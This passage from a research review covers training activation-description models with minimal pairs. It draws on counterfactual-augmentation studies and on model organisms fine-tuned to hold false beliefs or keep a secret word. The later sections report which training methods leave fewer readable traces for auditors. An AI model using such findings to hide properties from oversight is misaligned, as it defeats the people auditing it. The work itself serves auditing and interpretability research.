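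Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts. Swaps that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, so the model seems to use some of the same computation for both. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. However, each of their models learned only one kind of edit. When Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty to training on CHIVE's claims, the model's behaviour barely changed, but its predictions did not improve.

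Injected activations complicate this test because a copy of the target can read them more easily than a model with a different internal format. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, then gave them activation differences from pairs of factual sentences. They scored each description by how well it predicted where the vector would be active, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32 on its own differences and Qwen scored 12. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also scored 12, but its score rose to 21 after the researchers trained a mapping between the two Llama models' activations. At least part of the copy's advantage therefore comes from compatible formats.

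In a further experiment, Li and colleagues combined injected activations with labels taken from the model's behaviour. They gave Qwen a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers, and replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt about Rome. The explainer received the original prompt and the replacement activation, and predicted whether the answer would change and to what. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 64.0% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's correctly 54.1% of the time. Qwen still reached 59.9% when trained without the replacement activation, so most of its success came from the text and the patterns in the training data.

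## Where minimal pairs are narrow or artificial

Researchers have compared paired with unpaired training data for text classifiers, but not yet for description models. In the classifier method, called counterfactually augmented data, people edit each labelled text just enough to change its label, and the classifier trains on both versions. Early results were encouraging, but later ones revealed several problems that are likely to recur when people build pairs for description models.

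### Edits that cover too little

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers 65 cents per edit to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes, which produced 1,707 pairs for training. A simple word-counting classifier trained only on the original reviews was right on 80% of original test reviews and 51% of edited ones, which is no better than chance. It had learned to rely on words such as "romantic", which it treated as a sign of a good review, and "horror", which it treated as a sign of a bad one. The workers left such words alone, so in the combined data each word appeared about equally often with both labels and lost its influence. The same kind of classifier trained on both originals and edits was right on 84% of original test reviews and 87% of edited ones.

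Training on pairs also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. With 3,400 training examples in each case, the language model BERT classified 85.1% of Amazon reviews correctly after training on pairs, compared with 80.0% after training on unedited film reviews. The gains on Twitter and Yelp were about 4 points.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training on these edits did not bring the same benefit. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 1,700 original examples and their 6,600 edits, and separately on 8,300 ordinary examples from the same source. On MNLI, a test set with more varied text, the edited data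 did better than the 1,700 originals alone but no better than the ordinary data. Each original had four edited versions, so the edited set was less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

A deeper reason, which Joshi and He (2021) found in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that training on pairs can teach a model to ignore useful evidence that the editor left unchanged. Take the review "The soup was superb, and we finished every bowl." Both halves are good evidence that the reviewer liked the food. If an editor changes only "superb" to "awful", the empty bowls appear once with each label. Because the bowls are the same in both members of the pair, training reduces the weight on them to zero, just as it does for an irrelevant detail such as a sister's name.

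Joshi and He work this out for a linear model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each group of features has an average value of $y$ times some vector: $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for two groups of genuine clues, and $\mu_s$ for a spurious one. If the noise in every feature has variance 1, least squares on ordinary data gives the weights

$$\hat w=\frac{(\mu_1,\;\mu_2,\;\mu_s)}{1+\|\mu_1\|^2+\|\mu_2\|^2+\|\mu_s\|^2}$$

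so the model relies on all three. If editors reverse only the first group, the weights on the combined data become

$$\hat w_{\text{edit}}=\left(\frac{\mu_1}{1+\|\mu_1\|^2},\;0,\;0\right)$$

The spurious clue is gone, as intended, but so is the second genuine one. A model trained on such edits can provably do worse than one trained without them if the edited clues carry too little of the signal.

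Their experiments show the same pattern. They sorted the language-inference edits by kind and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The table shows percent accuracy on test examples with different kinds of edit.

| Training data | Replaced word | Inserted words | Changed quantity | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
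| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

A model trained on insertions did well on insertions but worse than the ordinary model on the other three kinds of edit, by 14 points on negation. Training on replaced phrases, a broader kind of edit, transferred best. Training on one kind of edit does not always hurt performance on the others. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, training with replaced words beat ordinary training on every kind of edit tested, though only slightly on negation.

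Using more kinds of edits helped. When Joshi and He added new kinds while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose. Collecting more edits of the usual kinds was less useful, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better. The edits also helped stronger models less. In one comparison, they barely changed BERT's accuracy (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

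Description models start out far more capable than RoBERTa, so if this trend holds, they have less to gain from pairs. A builder today can at least get varied edits easily, and the edits don't have to be strictly minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, and classifiers trained on the results beat those trained on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues in most tests on unfamiliar kinds of text.

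Narrow pairs may also cause less trouble for models that describe activations than for text classifiers. A text classifier has to learn separately that superb soup and empty bowls are good signs, but the target model may already combine them into a single representation of a satisfied diner. A description model that relies on this representation should follow any edit that changes it, while one that relies on adjectives will fail when the edit concerns the bowls. Training on one kind of edit and testing on another can help distinguish the two. A failure would be ambiguous, though, because a target model can represent one attribute along several directions, as Gemma did for the faithfulness of its reasoning.

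### Traces of the editing

Edits can also add misleading clues. The easiest way to make one sentence contradict another is to insert "not", and many workers did. In the language-inference data, most examples with a negation were already contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edits made this imbalance worse. On examples with a negation but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training to 55.7% with edited data. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness when a test added "and false is not true", which doesn't change the meaning, to the second sentence of each pair.

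Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a general account of how such clues arise. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature is informative by itself. For a yes/no label $y$ and any word $x_i$, that means

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\tfrac12$$

"Amazing" appears more often in good reviews than in bad ones, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic, negated or about something else, and reads the rest of the sentence before judging. This standard is strict, and Gardner and colleagues concede that a system meant only to classify real reviews should exploit the word. The standard suits description models better, because their purpose is to report how the target model interpreted the whole text.

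People who write examples drift from this standard without noticing. Gardner and colleagues model the drift as a habit of discarding examples. Whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, the writer throws the review away with probability $r$ and writes another. The share of positive labels among reviews with the word is then

$$p(y=1\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r=0.2$ the share is 56%. To detect such a bias, they compare the observed share $\hat p$ with one half, using

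$$z=\frac{\hat p-\frac12}{\sqrt{\frac14/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that contain the word. At 56%, $z$ is only about 1.1 for 100 examples, which could easily be chance, but about 3.5 for 1,000. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias as it was and makes it easier for a model to learn.

Whether edits remove the bias depends on how often they change the label. Suppose 80% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. If every edit reverses the verdict and keeps the word, only 20% of the edited reviews are positive, so the bias is reversed. If half the edits reverse the verdict, 50% are positive. Under strong assumptions of independence, Gardner and colleagues prove that when the original texts are biased, the edited texts can in practice be unbiased only if half the edits change the label. They then examined the contrast sets that Gardner had helped to build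 a year earlier. In the BoolQ sets, the median word appeared in edited examples whose label had changed 43% of the time, and almost all the words that were biased in the originals showed no more bias than expected by chance. In the film reviews, every edit had changed the label, and the edited texts were as biased as the originals.

This result applies only to the edited texts by themselves. A dataset that keeps both members of each pair is balanced for every word the edit leaves in place, even if every edit changes the answer, but not for the words the edit adds. Suppose 500 edits change "superb" soup to "awful" soup. A description model can then answer by detecting "awful" anywhere in the activations. The builder could add 500 reviews that still praise the soup and change only the parking, from "easy" to "awful". "Awful" then appears equally often with each answer, and the model has to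 detect what was awful. These additions are no-change pairs that reuse the words the other edits introduce.

Gardner and colleagues warn against overinterpreting their proof because real edits violate its independence assumptions. They also show that an editing procedure can satisfy the rule of one half on average and still create a bias. They advise monitoring the data word by word as it comes in.

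Editing also leaves traces in a text's style. In a test by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77% of the time. This does little harm if equal numbers of edits turn complaints into praise and praise into complaints. But if a builder produced all the praise by editing real complaints, a description model could answer "liked it" whenever a text seemed edited.

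### Text that the model would never produce

In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested minimal pairs by using them to look for errors that English–German translation systems hardly ever make. Machine translation researchers often pair a correct translation with a version containing a planted error and check which one the system assigns a higher probability. Vamvas and Sennrich planted two kinds of error. One replaces a noun with the vague word "Ding" ("thing"), and the other uses an overly formal genitive where German requires a dative. If the test is sound, the systems should almost never assign the higher probability to the version with the error.

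A small system trained to imitate a larger one preferred "Ding" 5.3% of the time and the wrong genitive 8.8% of the time when the pairs were built from human translations. The figures fell to 1.3% and 0.4% when the pairs were built from machine translations. The higher figures came from the wording of the human translations. For example, the system translated "appointment" as the common word "Ernennung", but the human translator had chosen the rarer "Personalie". The system gave "Personalie" such a low probability that "Ding" scored higher, although the system would never have written either word.

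One recommendation is to build pairs from machine-written text when the aim is to predict what a system will do in use. Such pairs can still reveal real faults: a small translation system preferred a translation with a missing clause 14% of the time. Human-written pairs are better for testing how a system copes with unusual input. A drawback of machine text is that translation systems tend to avoid difficult constructions, which reduced the genitive test from 3,404 pairs to 635.

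This problem affects description models in two ways. First, comparing the scores of "France" and "Norway" is a forced choice, which can favour the right country even when the model would answer "somewhere in Europe" if asked an open question. A tester should therefore collect free answers as well. Second, the target model's input can be artificial. A template sentence about a nurse in Lyon is unlike anything in a long conversation, and the target model may represent the city differently in the two contexts. Text written by the target model, or taken from real conversations as in CHIVE, is closer to what an auditor will examine.

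It is hard to make a pair both natural and minimal. If a builder edits a word in the target's own reply, one member of the pair is again text that the target did not write. If the builder edits the prompt and lets the target write a new reply, the two replies may differ throughout. One compromise is to sample replies to both versions of the prompt and keep one that is reasonably probable under both. The two members then share the same reply, and both are plausible. This will favour bland replies, so it probably suits attributes of the user or the instruction better than opinions stated in the reply.

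### Copies that differ in too much

Running one prompt through two fine-tuned copies of a model avoids unnatural text, since any text can be used, but the difference between the copies can be artificial. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known property. Some were trained to treat false facts as true, give bad advice, or keep a word secret, and one was trained to express a love of cats. The researchers ran each organism and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the activation differences at the first five tokens.

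These averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers translated them into vocabulary tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to that subject. When they added the average to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model wrote something like a baking manual in reply to unrelated requests. An automated agent that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results.

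The likely cause is overfitting. All the fine-tuning texts are about one subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary web text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

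This weakens the evidence from a pair of copies. If the "gold" model's activations contain a trace of gold on every text, a description model can name the word without detecting that the target is playing a game or hiding anything. It has still detected something that isn't in the text. But a model that learned a secret during broad training might have no such trace, and success on the copies would then be little evidence that a description model could detect that secret. The best results of Blasi Núñez and colleagues are consistent with this worry, since they came from positions before the user's message, where nothing had yet happened in the conversation.

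Minder and colleagues recommend diluting the fine-tuning data with unrelated text. Even one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5. Dilution also weakened the models' learning of the false facts, most clearly in a small Llama model.

Later work casts doubt on this remedy. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small model organisms in seven ways, adjusting the training so that all versions of a given property displayed it about equally often. The properties were false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Under these conditions, adding the same amount of unrelated data lowered an activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two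 and made little difference in four. The matching may explain the disagreement with earlier results. If dilution hides a property partly by weakening the behaviour, training the model until the behaviour returns to full strength would undo that part of the effect.

The training method made a larger difference. Szablewski and colleagues taught each property to fresh student models from a different family by training them on a fine-tuned model's replies. On average, the oracles identified the property in 16.3% of cases for these students, compared with 41.1% for the models trained directly. The figure was 5.6% for students of models trained with DPO. One explanation they offer is that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, and the students never see that data. Shuffling the training data had little effect, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.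 The model organisms had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

Advice on how to train model organisms now conflicts. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which worked with medical models, recommends using DPO, not mixing in chat data, and moving the trained weights partway back towards the original model's. Its evidence is a correlation between measures of realism and how easily the organisms could be audited.

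The safest way to build minimal pairs is to compare two copies made by the same recipe, such as the "gold" and "moon" models, instead of a copy and its original. Effects the recipe has on both copies, such as teaching them the format of the game, then largely cancel in the difference, but the trace of the word itself does not. A builder can measure how much that trace contributes by asking the description model for the secret word on unrelated text. If the model does as well there as on prompts about the game, the pairs mostly test for a constant trace. Making copies by several methods and reporting the results for each would also help, since a single method can make an oracle look excellent or useless.

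### The case for scale and variety

There is evidence that adding more kinds of training data might be a better use of effort than making these repairs. Karvonen and colleagues trained three versions of their Qwen3-8B oracle to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

| Training data | Labelled questions | Predicting nearby tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
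| All tasks, reduced | 160,000 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| All tasks, full | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

The reduced mixture beat the questions alone on most of the tests, despite having fewer than half as many labelled questions. The full mixture did best overall. In a broader comparison, the tasks were added one after another for four target models, and ten of twelve combinations of model and test gave their best result with every task included. Since an oracle can improve with 240,000 fewer labelled questions, a lack of carefully labelled contrasts may not be what limits it.

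Bauer and colleagues got their largest single gain without contrasting two inputs. They replaced the LatentQA questions and held the number of training tokens fixed, so the gain can't be due to quantity. They had found that many LatentQA questions are about details that the activations probably don't contain, which rewards guessing. The questions also concern a prompt that somebody else wrote, and an older model had generated them. For the new dataset, a language model had to write questions that can't be answered from the visible text but plausibly can be from the activations. Minimal pairs with identical tokens are also meant to make text inversion harder, and the gain is good evidence for doing so.

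Bauer and colleagues' benchmark includes a paired test, in which the oracle receives activations from the same tokens after different earlier contexts and a judge checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. They report a substantial improvement on this test, though their recipe doesn't pair examples. Better unpaired data can evidently teach an oracle some of what pairs are meant to teach.

They also tried rewarding this behaviour directly in a reinforcement learning experiment, where one of five criteria was whether the oracle's answer changed when it received activations from a very different context. They were not confident that this made the oracle more useful, as some scores rose and others fell. This is the nearest anyone has come to training an activation oracle on a contrast between inputs, but it is weak evidence about pairs. The criterion rewards any change in the answer, whereas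 a minimal pair would have supplied the right answer for each input. The reward also came from a language model that often misjudged the oracle's answers.

In the same work, narrow training never clearly beat linear probes, and oracles that learned tasks one at a time forgot the earlier ones. These results are a reason to spread minimal pairs through the main training mixture instead of saving them for a final stage.

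Bauer and colleagues point out that scale also has a weakness. The loss for predicting nearby tokens falls very reliably with more training, but an oracle may achieve this by fitting surface statistics, without doing better on the tests. Scale also doesn't help with an attribute that never varies in the training data, such as the secret word in the blind-spot experiments.

These ablations change which tasks and texts an oracle trains on, while pairing changes how the examples within a task are related. The ablations therefore don't isolate the effect of pairing, and a builder can make both changes. The closest evidence on pairing itself still comes from edited examples in text classification, where results are mixed. Researchers viewed such examples more favorably for evaluation, and even Huang and colleagues, who saw no obvious value in crowdsourced edits as training data, thought them worthwhile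 in test sets.

### Mixing pairs with other data

The results suggest that minimal pairs should be a modest share of a varied training set, perhaps a tenth, though this figure is a guess because nobody has measured the best share. Bauer and colleagues recommend that at least 10% of the data at every stage come from tasks other than the one in focus, but this sets only a loose upper limit of 90% on the share of pairs.

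Within that share, editing many contexts once is better than editing a few contexts many times. With room for 10,000 pairs about restaurant food, a builder could take 10,000 different reviews and edit each one once. The kind of edit should vary. Some edits could change an adjective, while others change the star rating, change what the diners did with their plates, or make a remark sarcastic. Kaushik and colleagues found eight such patterns in their workers' edits to film reviews, including turning a fact into an unmet expectation ("is fantastic" became "is supposed to be fantastic"), so people vary their edits somewhat without being told to. Half the edits should start from favourable reviews and half from unfavourable ones.

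A dataset should have about as many edits that leave the right answer unchanged as edits that change it, and both kinds should use the same words. Some of the no-change pairs take no extra work, because two restaurant reviews that differ only in what they say about the food are already a no-change pair for a question about the service. The dataset's builder can then count how often each word appears with each answer and check any word whose counts are clearly uneven.

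The test set needs at least one kind of edit that never appears in training, along with many unedited texts. CEBaB's original restaurant reviews would work for testing descriptions of food, because people labelled them too. An ordinary description model trained without pairs should be tested on the same data. If the model trained on pairs scores higher than the ordinary model on familiar edits but lower on unedited reviews, it has learned how the dataset builder edits.
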